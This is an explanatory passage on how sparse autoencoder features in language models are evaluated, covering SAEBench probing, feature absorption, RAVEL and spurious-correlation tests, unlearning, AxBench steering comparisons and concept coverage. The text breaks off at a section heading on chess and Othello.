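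A high score also doesn't prove that a feature represents the concept, since the feature could track something that merely accompanies it. For the task of identifying programming languages, Karvonen and colleagues skip the first 150 characters of each file to exclude most licence headers, which could reveal the language. Features that fire too often can also score well. Chanin points out that the probe learns a threshold for each feature, so weak activations in the wrong places barely lower the score.

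SAEBench has 35 such tasks from five datasets, which cover professions in short biographies, the product category and sentiment of Amazon reviews, human languages, programming languages, and news topics. Every SAE did much better than a baseline that uses single entries of the model's activation list instead of features and scored 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B. SAEs therefore gather these concepts into fewer units than the raw activations do. But differences between SAEs were small, and Karvonen and colleagues say that the metric does little to distinguish designs, widths or levels of sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs did best in the usual range of L0, but the highest scores at k = 1 came from wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200. The metric's leniency towards excess firing may have helped them.

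### The sae-probes version

Using more concepts can make the test more informative. SAEBench later added a variant called *sae-probes*, which uses 113 yes-or-no datasets from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Some of the tasks are much harder than recognising French, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence logically follows from another, or whether a named athlete plays basketball.

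Kantamneni and colleagues collected the datasets to compare SAE probes with ordinary probes on the model's activations, which usually did better. They choose features by the same difference in means, taken as an absolute value so that a feature can also count by being quiet when the concept is present:

difference for feature i = |mean of i on positive texts − mean of i on negative texts|

One variant of the SAEBench test uses the features only at the last token of each text, whereas the original version averages over all tokens. By the last token, the model has processed the whole text but may no longer represent a detail from the beginning.

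The probe is again a logistic regression, now with *L1 regularisation*, a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The penalty discourages the probe from relying on features that help only by accident in the training texts. The best penalty strength differs from task to task, so the experimenters choose it by *cross-validation*. They train probes at several strengths on part of the training data, test them on the rest, and keep the strength that works best. Besides accuracy, sae-probes reports AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive text higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC doesn't depend on the score threshold that separates yes from no.

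Chanin ran both versions on four widely used SAEs:

| SAE | Original, k = 1 | Original, k = 5 | sae-probes, k = 1 | sae-probes, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 16K features | 0.756 | 0.871 | 0.763 | 0.806 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65K features | 0.722 | 0.852 | 0.763 | 0.800 |
| GPT-2 Small, 32K features | 0.700 | 0.822 | 0.690 | 0.724 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32K features | 0.782 | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.785 |

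*Average accuracy over five runs, from Chanin.*

The two versions use different tasks, so their absolute scores are not comparable. They also lead to different conclusions. In the original, the wider Gemma SAE scores noticeably worse at k = 1 than the narrower one, possibly because the extra width split some concepts across features. In sae-probes, the two SAEs score about the same. Using five features instead of one raises scores by 0.09 to 0.13 in the original but by only 0.03 to 0.04 in sae-probes. How well single features capture concepts, and whether width makes this worse, therefore depends on which concepts are tested. Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics in his audit, though it still separated variants of one design poorly.

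### Feature absorption

An accuracy of 0.8 does not show which cases a feature misses. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examined the misses using the first letter of a word, a concept with an unambiguous answer for every word. In one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 looked like a "starts with S" feature, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines *precision*, the share of a feature's activations that are correct, with *recall*, the share of the concept's cases on which the feature fires. But the feature did not fire on the word "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe on the model's activations classified it correctly.

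Instead, feature 1085 fired, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms. Its decoder direction has a small component along the probe's "starts with S" direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12. That is about a fifth of feature 6510's, but feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Ablating feature 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but ablating it had no significant effect once the "starts with S" component was removed from its direction. The feature for "short" therefore carried the information that the word starts with S, in place of feature 6510. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*.

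Features are usually inspected by reading the texts that activate them most. For feature 6510, these texts would show only words starting with S, giving no reason to suspect that the feature misses some. This is a serious problem if the concept is deception or bias and someone relies on the feature to catch every case. In absorption, a general feature exists but misses some cases, whereas in feature sharding there may be no general feature at all. Absorption also differs from harmless splitting, where the features together cover the whole concept. For example, another SAE had one feature for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L".

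The sparsity objective favors absorption whenever one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so an SAE with a separate feature for each concept has to activate both on that word. It can activate only one if the "short" feature also represents "starts with S" and the general "starts with S" feature stays off.

Chanin and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", at right angles and of length 1. The number δ sets the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full):

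| | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General feature | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Specific feature | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

For the word "short", the activation is f₁ + f₂. The general feature's value is then 1 − δ and the specific feature's value is 1. The decoder returns (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂, so the reconstruction is perfect whatever δ is. The sum of the feature values, however, is 2 − δ, which falls as absorption increases. For another word starting with S, only the general feature fires, with a value of 1. The average penalty is therefore proportional to

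p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability that both concepts are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the general one is. If these are 5% and 20%, full absorption lowers the average from 0.30 to 0.25. Training has a reason to increase δ and no reason to stop before 1.

The proof allows the specific feature's decoder direction to be longer than 1, which is not allowed in many SAEs. With the length fixed at 1, the specific feature would need a value of √2 ≈ 1.41 under full absorption. Absorption would still lower the average, but by less than in the proof, to about 0.27.

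Small SAEs trained on artificial data behaved as the proof predicts. An SAE trained on four independent ground-truth features learned all four correctly. When Chanin and colleagues made one of them appear only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed version of that pair and learned the other two as before. A BatchTopK SAE also showed absorption on a larger set of features. It has no sparsity penalty, but absorption still helps it because an activation saved in one place can be used to improve the reconstruction elsewhere.

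When the general concept varied in strength, absorption was partial. The general feature had a value of 1 when its concept appeared alone and 0.22 when both concepts were present at full strength. If the general concept's strength fell to 0.75 while the specific one was present, the feature switched off. A test that counts only features that switch off completely would therefore miss some absorption.

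### Measuring absorption

The original metric is meant to detect clear cases of absorption, like "short". For each letter, Chanin and colleagues train a probe on the model's activations and use k-sparse probing to find the SAE's main features for that letter. They start with the best single feature and add another as long as it raises the probe's F1 by more than 0.03, so that a harmless split into uppercase and lowercase features doesn't count as absorption. They then collect the words that the activation probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main features activate.

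For each of these words, they estimate how much ablating each active feature would lower the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the other letters. A word counts as absorbed if the largest effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the activation probe classifies correctly.

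Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and their own for small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They consider the measured rate an underestimate because it excludes partial absorption and absorption by several features together. The metric also doesn't work in later layers. From about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, the model has already copied the first letter from the word's position to the position where it outputs its answer, so ablating features at the word has almost no effect.

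SAEBench replaces the ablation with a measurement of directions, which works at every layer. Karvonen and colleagues train the letter probes on 80% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, and find the main features for each letter as before. For each remaining token, they measure three quantities along the probe's direction:

- the length of the model's activation in that direction, which represents how much "starts with S" there is to explain;
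- the part that the main features contribute, where each feature's contribution is its value multiplied by the component of its decoder direction along the probe's direction;
- the part that other features with positive contributions supply, which are the candidates for absorbing features.

A token can count only if the probe classifies it correctly and the main features contribute less than the activation contains. Its score is then

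absorption score = A / (A + M)

where A is the total contribution of the absorbing features and M that of the main features. Suppose the activation for "short" contains 8 units of "starts with S", the main features contribute 2 and the absorbing features 6. The score is 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75, meaning that absorbing features carry three quarters of the SAE's representation of the first letter. The original metric would have ignored this token, because a main feature still fires.

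If the main features account for the whole activation, the token's score is 0. The SAE's score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly. If one in ten of these tokens scored 0.75 and the rest scored 0, the SAE's score would be 0.075. Karvonen and colleagues publish 1 minus this number, here 0.925, so that higher is better.

The formula can require absorbing features to meet certain minimums, such as a minimum similarity to the probe, but the default settings turn these requirements off. Any active feature that points even slightly along the probe's direction counts, even if it does so by accident, and the formula does not subtract features that point the other way. The score therefore measures how much of the letter's representation lies outside the main features, and some of that may not be absorption like that in the "short" example.

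The absorption score separates SAE designs clearly, unlike sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues report a 30 to 40% advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on the tests with the clearest differences, including this one. ReLU SAEs did worst. P-annealing SAEs consistently beat Gated SAEs on absorption but did worse on loss recovered, so better reconstruction doesn't ensure less absorption. Absorption increased with dictionary width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. This is probably because a wider dictionary has room for more features tied to single words, and each of these can absorb a general concept. The smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activations without such features, so a general feature that covers every case is more useful there.

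### Hierarchies other than spelling

All of this evidence concerns first letters, which are easy to label but an unusual kind of concept. The argument about sparsity should apply equally to "pig" and "mammal", or "India" and "Asia", but SAEBench doesn't test these pairs. An SAE design could do well on spelling and badly on categories of meaning. Some general features for geography and species faded in Peng and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that general concepts can also go missing in categories of meaning.

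*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested families of nouns, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear", from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The paper uses "absorption" to mean that specific concepts lose their own features and a shared family direction represents them all, which is nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues describe.

Their theory compares the costs of the two arrangements. Suppose k members of a family are active at once, each active feature costs λ, and each member differs from the shared direction by a component of length α. Separate features reconstruct the activation perfectly at a cost of λk. One shared feature costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k. The shared feature is cheaper when

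λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold for sharing is 0.5 for two active members and 0.33 for four, so it falls as more members are active together. There is no threshold for a single active member, because one specific feature carries the same penalty as one shared feature and leaves no error. A single active member is probably the usual case in text, since a token rarely names two fruits at once. To study larger values of k in a real model, Zhang and colleagues had to add together activations recorded for single words.

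In direct comparisons of the costs on artificial data, the formula predicted the switching point to within 15% in all 30 settings. Trained TopK SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings and learned a mixture of shared and specific features in the other four.

For real SAEs, they measured how much more closely the dictionary's decoder directions matched a family's shared direction than the directions of its individual members. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, this gap was smaller in families with a higher estimated threshold, as the theory predicts. They settled on the measure using 50 families, then tested it on new ones. The rank correlation between the gap and the threshold, adjusted for family size, was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. The result did not appear in families of randomly chosen words.

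This is evidence that meaning hierarchies affect what a dictionary contains, but the measure uses decoder directions, not activations, so it can't show whether a "fruit" feature fails to fire on "pear", as the "starts with S" feature fails to fire on "short". Zhang and colleagues also replaced their planned main test, which was based on individual examples, after finding that family size dominated the result. A direct equivalent of the spelling score would need a probe for each general category and a list of words in it, which WordNet could supply.

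### Words with several meanings

A feature can also be too broad, covering two concepts that should be separate. Words with more than one meaning can be used to test for this, because the token stays the same while the concept changes. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, built such a test, PS-Eval, from an existing collection of labelled sentence pairs. PS-Eval has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half. For example, one pair with different meanings uses "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in another about a gap between teeth.

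For each sentence, Minegishi and colleagues find the feature with the highest value on the shared word. A good SAE should have the same top feature in both sentences if the word's meaning is the same, and different top features if it is not. In the "space" example, they also checked which output words each top feature makes more likely. These included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity" for the astronaut sentence, and "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated" for the teeth sentence.

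Such clean examples were not typical of the publicly available SAEs they tested:

| SAE trained on | Same top feature, same meaning | Same top feature, different meanings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 62% | 0.66 |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% | 0.52 |

*Calculated from Minegishi and colleagues' recall and specificity.*

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. For the Gemma SAE, the top feature was almost as likely to stay the same when the meaning changed as when it did not. Even for GPT-2 Small, most pairs with different meanings had the same top feature.

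Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on the fourth layer of GPT-2 Small. Accuracy rose from 0.60 with 8 times as many features as activation dimensions to 0.67 with 64 times as many, then stopped improving. ReLU SAEs had the highest F1 (0.76), followed by JumpReLU (up to 0.67) and TopK (up to 0.66). They conclude that designs with better reconstruction at a given sparsity don't necessarily separate meanings better.

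The order of the last two means little, because an SAE can score well on F1 here without ever changing its top feature. An SAE whose top feature was the same in every pair would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. The best JumpReLU SAE came very close to this, with a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.50. A TopK SAE with k = 384 had a slightly lower F1 but distinguished meanings far better, since its top feature was the same in 62% of pairs with one meaning and only about 27% of pairs with two. These SAEs were also much less sparse than usual. The ReLU SAE had an average of 531 active features per token, for activations with only 768 dimensions.

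The test's main weakness, as Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge, is that it uses only the strongest feature, which may reflect something other than the word's meaning. For example, an SAE with a strong feature for the word "space" itself and weaker ones for outer space and for gaps separates the meanings correctly but fails the test. Minegishi and colleagues also compared complete lists of feature values for pairs with different meanings, and found them further apart than the model's raw activations. However, lists that are mostly zeros tend to overlap less whatever they represent, so the comparison would need pairs with the same meaning as a control. The researchers suggest that future versions of the test use the whole distribution of feature values.

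## Changing one concept while leaving others alone

Probing and absorption tests show whether a feature fires on the right texts, but not how changing the feature affects what the model does. That effect matters for correcting a false belief or removing a bias without side effects. Such edits need a *disentangled* dictionary, which requires two properties that Karvonen and colleagues call completeness and isolation. *Completeness* means that a small group of features captures the whole of a concept, so removing the group removes the concept. (Zhang and Wang use the same word for a different requirement, that every concept has a feature.) *Isolation* means that different concepts have different groups of features, so removing one concept leaves the others intact. If 200 features share the concept of gender and represent nothing else, gender is isolated, but no small group captures it completely.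 If one feature carries all of gender and half of profession, gender is complete but not isolated.

Older scores for disentanglement assume that the experimenters know every factor that generated the data. To apply these scores to SAEs, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a grammar to generate sentences with four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features tracked only one property, but each property was spread over many features, and a probe usually kept improving until it had about ten of them. The SAEBench tests need labels only for the concepts they test, and they change the features instead of just observing them.

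### RAVEL

A language model represents several facts about Paris, such as its country, continent and language. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an experimenter can change one of these facts in the model without changing the others. Its dataset covers five kinds of entity, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs, each with at least four attributes.

The test copies feature values from one text to another. The model reads a prompt such as "Paris is in the country of" and, separately, a sentence about Tokyo. The experimenters use the SAE to encode the activations at the last token of each city's name, copy the values of certain features from Tokyo to Paris, decode the result and let the model continue. If those features represent only the country, the model should complete the sentence with "Japan" but still answer "French" when the prompt is about the language people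 speak in Paris.

To choose the features, Karvonen and colleagues train a mask with one adjustable number mᵢ for each feature. During training, each feature of Paris takes a blend of the two values:

new value = (1 − wᵢ) × Paris value + wᵢ × Tokyo value, where wᵢ = σ(mᵢ / T)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The temperature T falls from 1 to 0.0001 during training, which pushes each weight wᵢ close to 0 or 1, so by the end the mask either swaps a feature or leaves it alone. Half of the 7,000 training examples train the mask to change the target attribute, and the other half train it to preserve the other attributes. A further 3,000 examples form the test set.

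The result has two parts. The *cause* score is the share of tests in which the target attribute changes to Tokyo's value. The *isolation* score is the share of tests on other attributes in which the answer stays correct for Paris. The final score is their average:

disentanglement = (cause + isolation) / 2

A cause score of 0.7 and an isolation score of 0.9 average to 0.8. An intervention that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because the target never changes and everything else stays correct. Replacing the whole activation mostly changes the target and everything else too, and it scored about 0.4 in Huang and colleagues' tests. A score therefore means little unless it is clearly above 0.5.

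Karvonen and colleagues report a ceiling of 0.87, using a supervised method that learns a rotation of the activation space together with a mask. The method can therefore pick out almost any directions, instead of only those in an SAE's dictionary. This ceiling is a practical reference, not a proven maximum. A perfect score may be impossible because the model may not store the facts separately. In Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate with every supervised method they tried, so the Paris example is one of the harder cases. Language and continent were easier to separate.

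Huang and colleagues' own SAE scored 0.49 on new entities and 0.47 on new prompts, no better than leaving the model unchanged, while their best supervised method scored 0.60 and 0.66. But they trained that SAE on only 100,000 sentences per kind of entity and chose its features with a linear classifier instead of a mask, so the result is weak evidence about newer SAEs.

RAVEL is also a weak test of completeness, since the score does not limit how many features the mask may swap. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) applied the SAEBench procedure to the country attribute of cities, using three SAEs with about 65,000 features each. The mask selected 2,828 features in the TopK SAE, 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE and 12,900 in the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of its dictionary. Many of these features rarely fire on the prompts, so swapping them does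 little, but there are still far too many for a person to inspect.

### Spurious correlation removal

Swapping a few strong features can change the model's answer even if other features still encode the old one. Karvonen and colleagues therefore use two more metrics, which measure how much of the concept is left after features are set to zero. Both need only stored activations and probes, without running the language model again for every intervention.

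*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned the wrong thing. Karvonen and colleagues take short biographies with labels for profession and gender, and train a probe to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. Since profession and gender always coincide in this set, the probe can rely on either. They train a second probe to predict gender, find the features that contribute most to it, usually 20, and set those to zero. They then test the first probe on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses, where a probe relying on gender alone would be right only half the time. The score is

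SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the biased probe's accuracy on the balanced set before the ablation, A_abl its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. Suppose these are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.95. The score is 0.15 / 0.35 ≈ 0.43, so the ablation recovers 43% of the accuracy that the biased training data cost. If the ablation did more harm to profession than good, the score would be negative.

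A low score can mean that the dictionary fails on completeness, because other features still encode gender. Gender information may also remain in the part of the activation that the SAE can't reconstruct, which the experimenters add back after the ablation. Or the dictionary may fail on isolation, because the ablated features also encode profession. SCR doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also covers few concepts. The suite uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the unwanted signal, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, with sentiment as the unwanted signal.

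SCR automates an earlier method, SHIFT, in which a person inspected the features and chose which to remove. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), which introduced the automated metrics, compared scores with and without a language model filtering the features for interpretability. The scores had a correlation of 0.81, so the unfiltered version, which takes less compute, is a reasonable substitute. SAEs for Gemma-2-2B reached an average of 85% of their final score in the first 10% of training. SCR may therefore reveal little about features that take longer to learn.

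### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs data in which two labels can be made to coincide. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) works with any set of texts sorted into several classes, such as biographies grouped by profession. Karvonen and colleagues train one probe for each class and find the features that contribute most to it. They then ablate the features for one class at a time and measure how much each probe's accuracy falls.

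Let the damage D(i, j) be the accuracy of the probe for class j before the ablation of class i's features, minus its accuracy afterwards. The score is

TPP = average of D(i, i) − average of D(i, j) for i ≠ j

Suppose that ablating the dentist features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.70 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.03 on average. If the other four classes behave the same way, TPP is 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22. The formula printed in the SAEBench paper subtracts accuracy before ablation from accuracy after, which would give −0.22 for this good result. Karvonen and colleagues treat high scores as good, so they must have meant to subtract accuracy after ablation from accuracy before.

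A score of zero can mean either that the ablation did nothing, which is a failure of completeness, or that it harmed all the probes equally, which is a failure of isolation.

Unlike SCR, TPP doesn't adjust for the probes' initial accuracy. In one comparison, SAEs trained on a language model with random, untrained weights had higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the finished model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because probes on the untrained model start from a much lower accuracy. TPP scores are therefore comparable only between SAEs for the same model, and Chanin's audit of the suite found that both TPP and SCR fail basic checks even for SAEs on the same model.

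### Unlearning

The suite's remaining disentanglement test measures how well an SAE can be used to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. Karvonen and colleagues discard features that fire too often on ordinary Wikipedia text, select the 10 or 20 that fire most often on texts about hazardous biology, and set these to large negative values whenever they activate. The model then answers multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and on unrelated subjects such as history and geography. The result is the lowest biology accuracy among settings that keep accuracy on the unrelated subjects above 99%, so forgetting more biology can't make up for a larger loss on other subjects.

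The test depends heavily on the model and layer. Only one of the available question sets could be used with Gemma-2-2B, because the model performed too poorly on the others. SAEs from the latest layers tested, in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, scored near zero at every width.

### How the designs compare

On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on RAVEL, SCR and TPP in the usual range of L0, despite slightly worse reconstruction. ReLU SAEs scored worst on all three. The Matryoshka advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200. On SCR and TPP, the designs ranked in the same order when Karvonen and colleagues ablated 5 or 50 features, but not when they ablated 500.

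Width affected SCR differently from reconstruction. With 20 features ablated, SCR fell in most designs as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000, but generally rose in Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting caused the decline. If a wide dictionary has separate features for "she", women's first names and many other signs of gender, 20 features cover less of the concept. The Matryoshka design favours general features, which probably limits this splitting.

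A simpler explanation is that 20 features are a smaller share of a wider dictionary. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 features at budgets from 5 to 500 ablated features. Most designs still got worse with width. Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs improved, though the ReLU SAEs started from the lowest scores of any design. The smaller share therefore doesn't fully explain the decline, but the comparison doesn't establish that splitting is the cause. All the SAEs were trained on the same amount of data, so the features of the wider ones may also have been less well trained. In the Gemma Scope collection, SCR and TPP also got worse with width, up to a million features.

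Surprisingly, TPP and RAVEL gave higher scores to SAEs with an L0 above 400, far beyond the range that researchers normally consider interpretable, while SCR did not. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse SAEs have to pack several concepts into each active feature, which would make the concepts harder to separate. Better reconstruction could also explain the RAVEL result. The test leaves out the part of the activation that the SAE can't reconstruct, because adding it back lowered the scores. A denser SAE reconstructs more, so the model has more of its original information when it answers, which could raise the score even if the SAE separates concepts no better.

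### Supervised dictionaries

The ceiling for RAVEL shows how far an SAE falls short of a method that learns from labels. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) took this comparison further in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* by building an entire dictionary from labels. They used a task that researchers already understood well in GPT-2 Small, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once.

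Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that occurs once, the name that is repeated, and which of them comes first. For each value of each attribute, Makelov and colleagues average the activations over all sentences with that value and subtract the overall average. This gives one vector for "the single name is Mary", another for "the repeated name is John", and so on. An activation is then approximately

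overall average + vector for single name + vector for repeated name + vector for order

To change Mary to Anna, the edit subtracts Mary's vector from the activation and adds Anna's. The test compares the model's output after this edit with its output when the activation is replaced by one from a real sentence about Anna. The outputs agreed more than 80% of the time. This shows that the model's activations can be edited cleanly on this task, so an SAE's failure here can't be attributed to the model.

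For SAEs, a step-by-step search chose the edit for each sentence separately. It removed a few features and added a few from the activation of the real target sentence, aiming to bring the edited activation as close as possible to that target. The features didn't need to be interpretable. SAEs trained only on sentences from this task could change the order of the names with two to six features, and the single name to a small extent. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more features, and their edits sometimes replaced nearly the whole reconstruction, which makes success trivial. These general SAEs did no better than SAEs trained on the task's sentences with random, fixed decoder directions.

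Even so, the general SAEs had many features that matched the attributes well. These SAEs were still poor tools for editing, so features can be explainable without being useful for editing. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs thoroughly, and most of the general ones had only 2 to 12 active features per token, so later SAEs might do better.

In the same comparison, Makelov and colleagues found a problem they call *feature occlusion*, which researchers couldn't diagnose from the SAEBench scores. At one point in the network, the activations carried both the single and the repeated name, and removing either had a similar effect on the output. Yet across a wide range of widths and sparsity penalties, the SAEs learned features for many single names but few repeated ones. The vectors for single names were slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, the SAEs began to learn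 more repeated names. Training rewards reconstruction, so a concept with a slightly larger effect on the activations can keep an SAE from learning another that affects the model's output just as much.

Building a supervised dictionary requires knowing which attributes the task depends on, so this kind of comparison is hard to extend beyond a few well-studied tasks. It also favours concepts people chose in advance, although an SAE may divide the same information differently without being wrong.

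### Steering against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on far more concepts. For each model layer tested, it took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope features and used GPT-4o mini to write texts with and without each concept. Each method had to detect the concept in new texts and to *steer* the model, which means changing its activations so that it brings the concept into its answers. SAE steering does this by adding a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activations.

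For steering, a language model judge gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The last two ratings are a rough test of isolation, because steering that disrupts other abilities lowers them. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0.

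| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

*Averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, from Wu and colleagues.*

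Prompting means telling the model to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small number of extra weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detection and steering. The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. This method takes almost no computation, yet it beat SAEs at both detection and steering.

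Comparing the two SAE rows separates the quality of the features from the quality of their descriptions. When the researchers used labelled texts to find the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary often contained a good detector, but the published description pointed to a different feature. Even so, 0.917 is barely better than the 0.914 scored by a classifier that only counts words. Choosing better detectors did not improve steering, and the linear probe had one of the best detection scores but almost the worst steering score, so a direction that identifies a concept does not necessarily produce it.

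Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the way AxBench selected and labelled features was unfair to SAEs. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts by topic, and matched tags to features that fire often in posts with the tag and rarely in others. They then excluded features with little direct effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches per forum. On Gemma-2-9B, steering with these features came close to AxBench's LoRA score for several forums but remained below prompting. Leaving out the check on direct effects made only a modest difference, so features chosen for what they detect often steered the model towards the same topic.

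This is good evidence that some SAE features steer much better than AxBench's averages suggest, but weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, whereas the forum tags were simpler. Prompting also scored higher with the tags, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the tags that best matched a feature, but someone who wants to steer a model usually has a particular concept in mind and needs the dictionary to contain a feature for it.

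### Effects that change with the text

In their artificial sentences, Mueller and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting a property and controlling it. Most features tracked only one of the four properties, but steering the top feature for one property often changed several others. Features that look separate in their activations can still have overlapping effects, because the rest of the network transforms whatever the experimenter adds or removes.

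Hoang and colleagues examined these later effects directly in July 2026. Removing a feature always changes the reconstruction along the same line, its decoder direction. They asked whether the effect on the model's output is equally consistent. For each feature, they collected up to 64 texts on which it was active, removed it from the reconstruction, and recorded the change in the model's scores for every possible next token:

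change = scores without the feature − scores with the feature

They compared the directions of these changes across texts. If removing a feature always lowers the scores of the same tokens and raises the scores of the same others, the changes point in the same direction and the feature has one predictable effect. The changes may also vary within a few directions or have no simple pattern. The table covers the features that the RAVEL mask selected for a city's country.

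| SAE | Features with enough data | One consistent direction | Some simpler structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

*From Hoang and colleagues. "Enough data" means at least eight texts with a measurable effect; "some simpler structure" means mainly a few shared directions.*

Consistent effects were very rare, even among features chosen for their role in changing a single fact. But an inconsistent effect doesn't prove that a feature is entangled. Even if a feature stands only for France, removing it might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and "Spain" in another. The mask also selected thousands of features, many of which may have little to do with the country. The results, which come from a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, do undermine the assumption that a feature's effect in a few examples predicts its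 effect elsewhere.

Some features can't have a fixed effect because the tokens they need to promote depend on the prompt. A feature that helps the model copy a word has to promote "apple" in one text and "car" in the next, so no fixed list of output tokens can describe what it does. Hoang and colleagues also looked for features that were active in nearly all examples of tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. In one task, the model had to learn from the prompt which label went with which trigger words. Removing nine features from the TopK SAE lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Of the 239 features selected across all such tasks and SAEs, only three had one consistent direction.

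## How many concepts the features cover

The tests described so far start from a feature, or from a concept that researchers have chosen. A dictionary could pass all of them and still lack features for most of the concepts the model represents. This gap is hard to measure, partly because researchers use "coverage" and related words for three different quantities.

*Reconstruction* is how much of the activations the SAE can rebuild, as measured by explained variance and loss recovered. *Dictionary use* is the share of features that ever fire, so it is 100% when no features are dead. *Concept coverage*, the sense of "coverage" used so far, is the share of the model's concepts that have a feature.

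A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and use all its features but cover few of the model's concepts. Suppose a model has 1,000 concepts, each with its own orthogonal direction and the same strength whenever it is present. Fifty common concepts appear on 10% of tokens each, and the other 950 appear on 0.01% each. A concept that is present with probability p contributes variance in proportion to p(1 − p). The common concepts therefore contribute 50 × 0.09 = 4.5 units of variance, and the rare ones about 950 × 0.0001 = 0.095. An SAE with 200 features could split every common concept into four narrower ones and ignore the rare ones. It would explain 98% of the variance and have no dead features, but cover only 50 of the 1,000 concepts (5%).

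Zhang and Wang's reconstruction-based measure of completeness would not detect this problem. Concept coverage can also improve while reconstruction gets worse. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs for image models. These SAEs usually process each patch of an image separately, so a feature for grass may fire on some patches of a lawn and not on their neighbours. When they trained SAEs to take neighbouring patches into account, the features matched annotated concepts better, but reconstruction got worse, mainly in fine visual detail.

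### Chess and Othello

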